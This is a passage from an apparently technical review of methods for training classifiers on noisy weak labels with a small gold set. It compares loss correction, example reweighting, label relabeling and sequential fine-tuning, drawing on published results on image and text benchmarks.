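Hendrycks and colleagues tested GLC in 2018, before fine-tuning a pretrained language model became the usual way to build a text classifier. Their film-review classifier was a small recurrent network that learned its word representations from scratch. They took correctly labeled datasets, kept a fraction of the labels as gold and corrupted the rest in one of two main ways. "Flip" noise moves a share of each class's labels to one other class, while "uniform" noise replaces a share of the labels with classes drawn at random.

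They repeated each test at 11 corruption strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and reported the area under the error curve. This is roughly the average test error, in percent, over all the strengths, so lower is better. With 5% of the labels trusted, the scores were:

| Dataset and gold labels | Noise | Gold-only | Plain mixing | GLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (2,500) | Flip | 39.6 | 53.3 | 6.6 |
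| CIFAR-10 photographs (2,500) | Uniform | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.0 |
| IMDb film reviews (1,250) | Flip | 36.9 | 49.2 | 25.2 |
| IMDb film reviews (1,250) | Uniform | 36.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (about 390) | Flip | 45.4 | 50.2 | 24.9 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (about 390) | Uniform | 45.4 | 27.5 | 24.2 |

A comparison with an older method, Forward, shows where GLC's strong results on flip noise come from. Forward uses the same corrected loss but estimates the matrix without gold labels, by assuming that the examples on which the first classifier is most confident truly belong to the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 with flip noise, Forward scored 38.6. Adding the 2,500 gold images to its training data, without using them to estimate the matrix, gave 47.8. GLC also used them to estimate the matrix and scored 6.6. This is the best evidence for the central claim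 of joint correction, that gold labels can be more useful as information about the weak labels than as extra training examples.

The results also supported the sampling argument. With 5% trusted data on CIFAR-100, GLC has only 25 gold images per class to estimate a matrix with 9,900 free entries. Yet replacing its estimate with the true matrix improved its score under flip noise by only 0.96 points. Flip noise makes the matrix easier to estimate than its size suggests, because nearly all of those entries are zero.

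However, the measure favors correction. At five of the 11 flip strengths, those above 0.5, most examples in each class have the same wrong label. Plain mixing then learns the wrong answer almost everywhere, while a method that accounts for the swap can reverse it. By comparison, a small model that labels 80% of reviews correctly corresponds to a strength of about 0.2. With uniform noise, where the true class remains the most common label until the labels become pure noise, GLC's lead over plain mixing on IMDb reviews was only 1.7 points. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was still large, but Forward scored 9.1 there without any gold labels.

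GLC did worse than plain mixing on photographs of house numbers with uniform noise and 1% trusted data, with an error rate of 28.1% against 25.5%. With flip noise and only 0.1% trusted data, it did much better, with 19.4% against 51.0%. The network trained only on gold labels had an error rate of 80.4% in that setting, the same as always guessing the most common digit.

The main tables include no model trained on weak labels and then fine-tuned on gold ones. This is a serious gap because sequential training might have done well on flip noise. A network trained on consistently swapped labels still learns features that separate the classes, and 2,500 gold images could then teach it which name belongs to which class. The results show that GLC beat gold-only training and plain mixing in most of these tests, but they don't show that correcting the loss is better than fine-tuning on gold labels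 afterwards. GLC's advantage over plain mixing was smaller when Hendrycks and colleagues used labels from a weak classifier.

### Labels written by language models

Researchers who now estimate corruption matrices for language models' labels mostly do so without gold labels. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had three language models rate the quality of 300,000 training examples from 0 to 5, which gives a 6 × 6 matrix. They assumed that each example deserves the same rating as the two examples most similar to it in text. How often these similar examples receive different ratings then gives a set of equations that determine the matrix. GPT-4o-mini mostly erred by one point, while the errors of the two smaller open models were more scattered.

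Pang and colleagues used the matrix to correct the ratings instead of the loss. They used it to estimate how many of the examples with a given rating were misrated, and identified the likely ones by their disagreement with neighbors. They then fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples selected for quality and variety, and it outperformed one trained on all 300,000. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reuses their method of estimating the matrix.

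The method has to assume that a language model's errors on neighboring examples are independent, which is doubtful for the kind of mistake that matters most here. A small model that reads irony literally will probably mislabel an ironic review and its ironic neighbors in the same way, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Gold labels would expose the error, and they also remove the need for another common assumption. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), which works from noisy labels alone, has to assume that each label is more likely to appear on examples of its own class than on examples of any other. GLC could handle flip strengths above 0.5 because it did not need this assumption.

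Two recent papers question the use of a single matrix. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, had Llama-3-70B choose which of nine relations held between two words in a sentence. About half of its labels were wrong. Its accuracy varied widely between classes, and it confused related ones, whereas artificial noise at the same overall rate affected all classes about equally. GLC can handle unequal error rates, but Ye and colleagues judged that the errors also depended on context. They therefore replaced the fixed matrix with a model that estimates the true label from both the weak label and the text. This model takes its first guesses from the labels of similar texts and uses no gold labels. A classifier fine-tuned directly on the weak labels was 51.6% accurate, and the new method raised this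 to 64.3%. On a set of news articles, the gain was only 1.5 points, and the resulting classifier was still less accurate than Llama's own labels.

Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, measured how label accuracy varies within a class. They used GPT-3.5 to label items in networks, such as research papers linked by citations. Its labels for database papers in one collection were 64.7% accurate on average, but accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of similar papers to 21.6% in another. A single matrix applies the same error rates to both clusters. When they corrected the loss with one matrix, as GLC does, mean accuracy over five datasets fell by 1.9 points.

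They instead estimate reliability separately for each cluster, again from agreement between neighbors. They use these estimates to decide which labels to accept or change, and leave the loss unchanged. Their noise model added only about half a point of accuracy on average, and nearly all of that disappeared when they merged the clusters into one matrix. Estimates based on the true labels did no better than their own, so the problem with the single matrix was its form, not a shortage of gold labels. A newer labeler, GPT-5.4-mini, still made uneven errors on some of the datasets.

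A developer with gold labels could estimate a matrix for each cluster directly, but dividing the labels among clusters would quickly increase the sampling error. With about six ironic gold reviews per class, an estimated error rate of 65% would have a standard error of almost 20 percentage points.

The original idea is better suited to tasks with only two labels and a roughly fixed error rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, presented in 2026, applies it to reinforcement learning where a reward model marks a language model's answers as good or bad. The method estimates how often the reward model mislabels each kind of answer and adjusts the training signal so these errors cancel out on average. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on math tasks and 1.5 on programming tasks.

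## The case for reweighting or relabeling weak examples

Reweighting and relabeling methods evaluate each weak label separately instead of estimating error rates for a whole class. They can accept the label "positive" on a plainly written review and reject it on an ironic one. Deciding which labels to reject is hard when only 50 reviews have gold labels.

### Weighting examples by their gradients

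*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving weight to a weak example if learning from it would lower the model's loss on the gold examples. The method, Learning to Reweight (L2R), tests this for every batch of weak examples during training.

Write θ for the strong model's parameters, fᵢ for its loss on weak example i, and G for its average loss on the gold examples. The gradient ∇fᵢ is the direction in which the loss on example i rises fastest, so training moves against it. A step with learning rate α and example weights ε₁ to εₙ leads to

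θ′ = θ − α(ε₁∇f₁ + … + εₙ∇fₙ)

By the chain rule, raising εᵢ slightly from zero changes the gold loss at θ′ at the rate −α(∇G · ∇fᵢ). Learning from example i therefore lowers the gold loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative.

L2R starts all the weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on them, which makes each weight proportional to ∇G · ∇fᵢ. It then replaces negative weights with zero, because training a model to increase its loss on an example tends to be unstable. Finally, it scales the weights in the batch to add up to 1:

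wᵢ = max(∇G · ∇fᵢ, 0) / (the sum of max(∇G · ∇fⱼ, 0) over all examples j in the batch)

If no example has a positive dot product, all the weights are zero. Here is the rule for a model with two parameters, a gold gradient of (1, 0) and a batch of three weak examples:

| Gradient of the weak example | Dot product with (1, 0) | Positive part | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
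| (0.5, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The weighted gradient is (1.7, 0.4), which points mostly along the gold gradient. Equal weights would give (0.5, 0.67), and a small step against that gradient would lower the gold loss less than a third as much.

Gradients can expose a wrong label because, in the last layer of a classifier, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the similarity of their features multiplied by the product of their errors, p − y. Suppose the strong model gives a 60% probability of "positive" to two similar ironic reviews that are actually negative. One has a gold label, so its error is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The small model has labeled the other "positive", so its error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The errors have opposite signs, so the dot product is negative and the weak example loses weight. If the small model had labeled the review "negative", both errors would be 0.6 and the example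 would gain weight. This only works if the strong model's features represent irony, which is more likely after pretraining.

The gold gradient also shifts toward the gold examples the model still gets wrong. Suppose the average error has fallen to 0.05 on the 38 plainly written gold reviews but is still 0.6 on the 12 ironic ones. The plain reviews then contribute 1.9 to the total error and the ironic ones 7.2, so a weak example's weight depends mainly on whether it helps the model with ironic reviews.

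Ren and colleagues tested L2R on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. When all the wrong labels named the same class, ordinary training on the weak labels reached 59.5% accuracy, giving the examples random weights without using gold labels reached 69.5%, and L2R reached 86.7% with only 100 gold images. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, random weights reached 86.1%, and L2R reached 86.9% with 1,000 gold images. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights discourage memorization. The gold labels therefore added little when the wrong labels were spread evenly, but a great deal when they all named one class.

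L2R also held its accuracy until the end of training, while accuracy under ordinary training fell as the model fitted the wrong labels. A developer who uses L2R may not have to set aside gold labels to decide when to stop training.

### Learning a rule for the weights

L2R calculates its weights from scratch for each batch. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead learns a weighting rule that carries over between batches. The rule is a small network with 100 hidden units that takes only the strong model's current loss on a weak example and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. A high loss means that the strong model gives the weak label a low probability, so the label is more likely to be wrong.

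Gold labels train the small network through the same dot product that L2R uses, between a weak example's gradient and the gold gradient. If the product is positive, the update raises the weight the network gives to examples with losses of about that size, and if it is negative, the update lowers it. Because the network gives similar weights to examples with similar losses, evidence builds up over many batches. In a test with 40% noise, the weights of mislabeled images settled during training, while L2R's kept fluctuating.

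The best weighting rule depends on the data. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, the weight learned by Shu and colleagues' Meta-Weight-Net fell as the loss rose. With correct labels but very uneven class sizes, it rose with the loss, which gave more influence to the rare classes. On Clothing1M, a set of a million product photographs with labels taken from sellers' descriptions, the weight first rose and then fell as the loss increased, favoring examples that were somewhat hard over those that were easy or probably mislabeled. With 7,000 gold images, Meta-Weight-Net reached 73.7% accuracy there, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training.

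Meta-Weight-Net also discards less good data than L2R. On CIFAR-100 with no wrong labels, ordinary training reached 80.0%, Meta-Weight-Net 78.8% and L2R 73.0%.

The rule's weakness is that it uses only an example's loss. A correct label on a difficult ironic review and a wrong label on a plain one can produce the same loss and so receive the same weight. If the strong model has already learned to read irony literally, its loss will be low on ironic reviews whose wrong labels reflect the same literal reading, and the rule will favor them.

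### Replacing the label

Even perfect weights can only remove a mislabeled example from training, not correct its label. If the small model mislabels 65% of 2,500 ironic reviews, perfect weights leave 875 of them to learn from, whereas perfect relabeling keeps all 2,500. Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2019), in *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, therefore train a second network to correct the labels. In their method, MLC, this network takes an example's weak label and the strong model's features for that example, and outputs a probability for each class. The strong model trains on these probabilities instead of the weak label. For a negative ironic review mislabeled "positive", the output might be 10% positive and 90% negative.

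The true labels of the weak examples are unknown, so MLC cannot check its corrections directly. Instead, it trains a strong model on the corrected labels and measures the model's loss on the gold examples, which should be low if the corrections are good.

L2R, Meta-Weight-Net and MLC are all approximate ways of solving one two-level optimization problem. Let φ stand for the quantities that the gold labels adjust. In L2R these are the example weights, in Meta-Weight-Net the parameters of the weighting network, and in MLC the parameters of the correction network. The problem is then:

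- Outer level: choose φ to minimize the gold loss G(θ\*(φ)).
- Inner level: θ\*(φ) is the θ that minimizes the loss on the weak examples, as weighted or relabeled according to φ.

An exact solution would require fully training the strong model for every candidate φ. L2R and Meta-Weight-Net replace each full run with a single trial step. MLC can take several trial steps, and Zheng and colleagues found that the extra steps helped when they corrupted more than 60% of the labels.

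They tested MLC by fine-tuning BERT, an early pretrained language model, on four text datasets with 100 gold labels per class. Across two kinds of artificial noise and ten noise levels, MLC was on average 0.9 to 5.7 percentage points more accurate than GLC and 9 to 14 points more accurate than Meta-Weight-Net. These averages include noise levels at which most labels are wrong and reweighting has few correct labels to use, so they exaggerate the benefit of relabeling when 80% of the labels are correct.

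Zheng and colleagues did not report results for training on the gold labels alone, because earlier studies had found that GLC and Meta-Weight-Net did better. But the text classifiers in the original GLC experiments were not pretrained, and training on 400 gold labels alone may work much better with BERT.

On Clothing1M, where the label errors are real, MLC reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for both GLC and Meta-Weight-Net. Part of this gain may come from having more gold labels. MLC had 50,000 gold images, while the Meta-Weight-Net figure is the same as the one Shu and colleagues obtained with 7,000.

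### What the two-level methods cost

Each update has to work out how the gold loss would change if φ changed, which means differentiating through a training step. Ren and colleagues estimate that L2R takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, ran several methods on the same hardware with 1,000 gold images. Their own method, EBOMLC, is a version of MLC that avoids the expensive derivative. These are the accuracies with 20% uniform or flip noise:

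| Method | Training time (GLC = 1) | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, flip | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 1.0 | 89.3 | 91.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 |
| L2R | 5.1 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 5.7 | 80.6 | 87.1 | 55.1 | 59.0 |
| MLC | 6.9 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 48.7 | 59.0 |
| EBOMLC | 3.0 | 92.2 | 90.7 | 62.9 | 64.9 |

GLC was the fastest method and beat L2R, Meta-Weight-Net and MLC in all four tests, even though those three used five to seven times the computation. However, the noise was class-conditional, as GLC assumes, so the other methods could not benefit from judging examples individually. MLC's results may also depend heavily on the implementation, since in the original MLC paper it beat GLC on CIFAR-100 by about three points, averaged over noise levels, with the same number of gold images.

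A small gold set causes a different problem, because it makes the average gold gradient noisy. Suppose the dot product of one helpful weak review's gradient with a single gold review's gradient averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1 across gold reviews. With 50 gold reviews, the standard error of the average is 0.14, so there is about a 24% chance that L2R gives this review no weight. With 1,000 gold reviews, the chance is below 0.1%. Because the same 50 reviews are reused at every step, the error from having so few doesn't average out as ordinary batch noise does.

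L2R needed few gold images in Ren and colleagues' own test, where every wrong label named the same class. When they cut the gold set to 15 images in total, across all ten classes, L2R lost only about two percentage points, and more than 100 images brought no further gain. A handful of gold images can reveal that pattern of errors, but twelve ironic reviews may be too few to show which of 2,500 weak labels are wrong.

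Reusing the gold labels at every step can also lead to overfitting. Ren and colleagues proved that L2R never increases the gold loss if the learning rate is small enough and each step uses the whole gold set. A falling gold loss is therefore weak evidence that the model will do better on new reviews, and the developer can't rely on the same labels to decide when to stop training. Once the model fits the gold reviews almost perfectly, the dot products are close to zero and their signs may be mostly due to chance, but L2R still scales the weights in each batch to add up to 1, which adds to the overfitting.

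L2R has some protection against overfitting, because gold labels affect the strong model only through the choice of weak examples. The model cannot memorize a gold review's label unless training on some weak examples moves its prediction toward that label. Nguyen and Ta removed this protection in a variant of MLC that also trains the strong model directly on the gold loss. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the variant's gold loss fell as intended, but its test accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 86.1% for the original MLC. EBOMLC reduces this overfitting by averaging the strong model's prediction with the correction network's before computing the gold loss.

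*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) evaluates the corrections on held-out weak labels to avoid using up gold labels. Its method reaches 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise. This would probably fail for the film reviews, because the held-out labels would contain the same misreadings of irony and the strong model would score better by repeating them.

### Filtering a language model's labels by trust

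Recent methods for language models often judge the weak labels without solving a two-level problem. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this before the strong model's training starts. A trust function is a small network that estimates the probability that a weak label is correct. Its input is the list of numbers in the weak model's last layer at the final word of its answer. These numbers can contain information about the answer's correctness that the answer itself doesn't show. The developer scores all the weak labels and trains the strong model in the usual way on those with the highest scores, which in effect gives every label a weight of 0 or 1.

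The trust function must be trained on gold labels, but these can come from a different dataset than the weak labels. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and used it to filter answers to five other question sets. For mathematics, they trained it on one set of problems and applied it to a harder set. Chess was the only case in which the gold and weak labels came from the same dataset, a collection of puzzles.

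The table compares strong models trained on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels, trust-filtered weak labels, or gold labels. The weak labels came from much smaller models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

| Task and strong model | Random weak labels | Trust-filtered weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
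| Competition math, Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering helped in every case, although the gains in math were small and OLMo2 remained far below gold-label performance in chess. In the last row, filtered weak labels beat gold ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter kept. About 95% of the kept labels were correct, and replacing them with the gold labels for the same puzzles gave 43.6.

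The filter favored easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the largest model's result, since a random selection with the same mix of difficulty scored only 35.9. A preference for easy cases could be a drawback for the film reviews. A good trust function would throw out most of the ironic reviews because the small model usually mislabels them, and the strong model would then have to handle irony using what it learned in pretraining.

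Trust functions also need more gold labels than the developer has. In chess, the AUROC for telling correct from incorrect weak labels was 0.76 with 100 gold labels, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. With 50 gold film reviews, the developer would do better to train the trust function on a large labeled dataset of, say, product reviews. But the developer could also train the strong model directly on that dataset, and the main results do not include this obvious baseline.

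The 50 gold reviews could still help to set the cutoff. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest scoring a small gold sample from the target task and choosing the lowest cutoff at which an upper bound on the error rate is acceptable. If r is the observed error rate among the n gold examples above the cutoff, then the true rate is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for a cutoff fixed in advance. With δ = 0.05 and all 50 gold reviews above the cutoff, the second term is 0.17. The developer could not guarantee an error rate below 17%, even if every one of the 50 weak labels were correct. Guaranteeing a rate of 10% would take 150 gold reviews above the cutoff without a single mistake among their weak labels.

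### Using the strong model's own answers

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to identify questions the strong model can answer without the weak label. They ask the strong model questions with known answers, record which ones it gets right, and train it to predict its own success. If the predicted chance of success on a new question is above 80%, they replace the weak label with the strong model's own answer. Otherwise they keep the weak label but adjust it slightly toward the labels of similar questions in the batch.

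The gold labels again come from another dataset, ARC, which contains school science questions. Lang and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model as the strong model and a 1.8-billion-parameter one as the source of weak labels. They also tested a control that learned to predict its own success on ARC but kept all the weak labels unchanged:

| Training | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
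|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Control: ARC training, weak labels unchanged | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Gold labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The full method gained about 2.5 points on each dataset. On SciQ and BoolQ, the control accounts for at least two thirds of that gain, so most of the benefit there came from the extra training with ARC's gold labels. Replacing weak labels contributed more on CosmosQA.

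The method also depends on the strong model judging its own knowledge correctly on unfamiliar tasks. After training on ARC, the model predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 0.48 on grade-school math problems, slightly worse than guessing. For the film reviews, self-assessment learned on science questions might not help with irony. If the strong model confidently read an ironic review literally, it would replace a correct weak label with its own mistake.

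### Rejecting one kind of error at a time

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, use no gold labels to train the model or to choose its best version. Their task is to mark the names in a text and give each a type, such as person or place. A language model that labels text for this task can miss a name, mark something that isn't a name, choose the wrong type, or misplace the start or end of a name.

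During training, the method finds words where the model's current prediction disagrees with the weak label. It uses the model's confidence to decide whether to ignore such a word in the loss, and sets the confidence threshold from the training data. One version considers only words that the weak labels leave unmarked, to catch missed names, and another considers only words that they mark as part of a name.

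Merdjanovska and colleagues tested these versions on four datasets, each with three sets of labels from large language models. They measured F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. The best version for each dataset raised average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points over ordinary training. Applying one threshold to every disagreement did much worse, and on a set of medical texts it lowered F1 from 69.6 to 64.4. A likely explanation is that the model's confidence follows a different distribution on words that aren't part of a name, which are most of the words, so a shared threshold removes many correct labels.

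The potential gain from perfect weights is far larger. On one dataset, when the researchers used the true labels to ignore every wrong weak label, F1 came close to that of a model trained entirely on gold labels. Finding the errors is therefore the main obstacle, at least on that task.

A few gold labels could help a developer choose which version to use. In 9 of the 12 label sets, the best version targeted the most common type of error, but a developer has to check some of the labels to identify that type. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the version for missed names when no type of error clearly dominates.

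## Direct comparisons on image classification

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested joint correction and sequential training on the same photographs. Joint correction usually performed better, and these results are still the main experimental evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the groups carried out the sequential training.

### Cleaning the labels of nine million photographs

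*Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision* (Veit, Alldrin and colleagues, 2017) argued that fine-tuning on gold labels wastes much of the information in them. Veit and colleagues used Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs, each of which can have several of 6,012 possible labels, such as "ball game" and "team sport". An image classifier produced the weak labels, and about 27% of them were wrong. People checked the classifier's labels on another 167,000 photographs. Veit and colleagues used about 40,000 of these as gold examples and the rest for testing.

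They first trained an Inception v3 network from scratch on the weak labels, then continued from there in different ways:

- Gold fine-tuning retrains the network's last layer on the 40,000 gold photographs. This is sequential training.
- Mixed fine-tuning retrains the last layer on one gold photograph for every nine weakly labeled ones, without correcting the weak labels.
- Label cleaning uses the same one-to-nine mix, but a second network corrects the weak labels first. It predicts the right labels from a photograph's features and its weak labels, and learns to do so from the gold photographs, which have both kinds of label.

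The researchers measured average precision, which is high when a model scores correct labels above wrong ones. The pooled version counts every label equally, so common classes dominate it, while the class average gives all 6,012 classes the same weight.

| Training after the weak-label stage | Pooled | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 61.8 |
| Gold fine-tuning | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 84.8 | 61.9 |
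| Label cleaning | 87.7 | 62.4 |

Label cleaning and mixed fine-tuning used the same photographs in the same proportions, so the difference between them is good evidence that correcting the weak labels helped. Label cleaning's lead over gold fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Gold fine-tuning improved the pooled score but lowered the class average, which Veit and colleagues attribute to overfitting on classes with few gold examples. But they trained every variant for 4 million batches of 32 photographs, so gold fine-tuning went through the gold set about 3,200 times, compared with about 320 for label cleaning. Stopping earlier might have prevented some of the overfitting.

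The experiment is useful as a guide to the film-review problem partly because its weak labels came from a real classifier, so their errors were not random, and partly because the method could take the content of each photograph into account. The method helped most for classes in which 20% to 80% of the weak labels were wrong. When nearly all of a class's weak labels are wrong, the gold set contains too few examples of correct weak labels to learn from.

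But the test also suited label cleaning. People had checked only the labels that the classifier proposed, and the researchers scored only those. The score therefore measures how well a model separates the classifier's correct labels from its mistakes, which is what the cleaning network learns to do.

### Fine-tuning compared with L2R

Ren and colleagues included sequential training in their tests of L2R, which weights weak examples by their gradients. In the results below, 40% of the weak labels were wrong. When the wrong labels all named one class, the researchers used a ResNet-32 network and ten gold images per class. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, they used a larger network, Wide ResNet-28-10, and 1,000 gold images. They trained both networks from scratch. The table gives accuracy in percent:

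| Training | CIFAR-10, one class (100 gold) | CIFAR-100, one class (1,000 gold) | CIFAR-10, even (1,000 gold) | CIFAR-100, even (1,000 gold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 15.9 | 8.1 | 46.6 | 9.9 |
| Weak labels only | 59.5 | 37.8 | 68.0 | 50.7 |
| Weak labels, then gold | 82.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 54.5 |
| Shorter weak stage, then gold | 85.2 | 55.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Random weights on weak labels, then gold | not tested | not tested | 86.6 | 58.5 |
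| L2R | 86.7 | 59.3 | 86.9 | 61.3 |

Fine-tuning on 100 gold images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.5% to 82.8%, whereas a network trained only on those images reached 15.9%. The fine-tuned network had evidently learned useful features from the weak labels, but it had also learned to predict one class too often, and the few gold labels were enough to correct most of that error.

Sequential training did even better when the weak stage did less harm to the model. Cutting that stage from 80,000 steps to 60,000 reduced L2R's lead on CIFAR-10 from 3.9 points to 1.5. When the wrong labels were spread evenly, giving the weak examples random weights before fine-tuning reduced the lead to 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, L2R still led these improved versions by about three to four points.

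Ren and colleagues also varied the number of gold images on CIFAR-10, using noise in which every wrong label was the same class. Fine-tuning did much worse than L2R with 15 gold images but caught up at around 1,000. They suggest that L2R uses gold images mainly to guide training, whereas fine-tuning has to learn from them directly, and that the two could work well together when the gold set is larger.

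### Fine-tuning compared with GLC and Meta-Weight-Net

Shu and colleagues compared Meta-Weight-Net, which learns a rule for weighting examples by their loss, with L2R, GLC and fine-tuning. Each method had 1,000 gold images. The experiments used Wide ResNet-28-10 for uniform noise and ResNet-32 for flip noise, which in this study changed labels to either of two other classes. The rows without noise come from Wide ResNet-28-10.

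| Dataset and noise | Weak labels only | Weak labels, then gold | L2R | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.6 | 95.7 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.1 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% flip | 76.8 | 82.5 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 70.8 | 74.1 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 80.0 | 80.9 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
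| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% flip | 50.9 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 43.0 | 46.4 | 51.0 | 62.2 | 58.6 |

Fine-tuning came last among the methods that used gold labels in every test with noise, often by a wide margin. It came first when the weak labels were all correct, because it doesn't discard or distort good labels. The change from first to last happens somewhere between no noise and 20% noise.

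However, the fine-tuning baseline was weak. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had already completed ordinary training on the noisy labels. Several methods in the same comparison did better without any gold labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, a method that focuses on low-loss examples reached 86.4% accuracy, about six points higher than fine-tuning with 1,000 gold images. With 20% flip noise, a method that combines the labels with the network's own predictions reached 88.3%, also about six points higher than fine-tuning.

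Much of the gap therefore comes from a poor first stage. Ren and colleagues' results with random weights show how much a better one could help, since they used the same network, the same 40% uniform noise and the same number of gold images. After fine-tuning, their model reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10, which cuts Meta-Weight-Net's lead from 8.8 points to 2.7. On CIFAR-100 it reached 58.5%, still about nine points behind Meta-Weight-Net.

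Loss correction has its clearest advantage on CIFAR-100 with 40% flip noise, where GLC reached 62.2%, compared with 46.4% for fine-tuning and 54.1% for the best method without gold labels. The errors followed a fixed pattern between classes, which is the assumption behind GLC. With 20% flip noise, two methods without gold labels reached about 63.5%, slightly more than GLC, so the matrix added little when fewer labels were wrong.

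### Clothing1M and its 50,000 gold labels

Clothing1M allows a test on real label errors. It has a million product photographs in 14 classes, such as "T-shirt" and "knitwear", and *CleanNet* (2017) puts the accuracy of the sellers' labels at about 62%. The dataset also has 50,000 images with gold labels for training, 14,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, introduced Forward correction, which normally needs no gold labels. On Clothing1M, however, they estimated the corruption matrix from images that had both a seller's label and a human annotator's. They trained a ResNet-50 on the million weak labels with this correction, then fine-tuned it on the 50,000 gold images and reached 80.4% accuracy.

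*CleanNet* also ends with gold fine-tuning but uses reweighting in the first stage. It gives an image more weight when the image's features resemble those of typical images of its labeled class. It learned this comparison from 25,000 images with both weak and gold labels. Hendrycks and colleagues later reported 80.7% with GLC, and 79.0% with Forward correction under the same procedure. All the networks in the table had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, or had started from a network that had.

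| Training | Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | ResNet-50 | 68.9 |
| Weak labels with Forward correction | ResNet-50 | 69.8 |
| Weak labels with *CleanNet* weights | ResNet-50 | 74.7 |
| Gold labels only | ResNet-50 | 75.2 |
| *CleanNet* weights, then gold labels | ResNet-50 | 79.9 |
| Forward correction, then gold labels | ResNet-50 | 80.4 |
| Forward correction, GLC's procedure | ResNeXt-50 | 79.0 |
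| GLC | ResNeXt-50 | 80.7 |

GLC's lead of 1.6 points over Forward correction under the same procedure suggests that its estimate of the matrix was better. Its lead over Patrini and colleagues' fine-tuned network is only 0.3 points. With 10,000 test images, a single accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The networks also differ. When training used only gold labels, replacing the older AlexNet with ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.2%, much more than 0.3 points. None of these researchers ran GLC and sequential training on the same network, so there is no evidence that GLC would keep its small lead if they did.

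GLC's result also comes partly from sequential training. Hendrycks and colleagues first fine-tuned the ResNeXt-50 for six epochs without correction, on data with mostly weak labels. They then added the correction and trained further, using the validation images to decide when to stop. The competing 80.4% also combines sequential training with correction, because Patrini and colleagues corrected the loss in the first stage. They did not fine-tune the network trained on the uncorrected weak labels, citing a lack of time.

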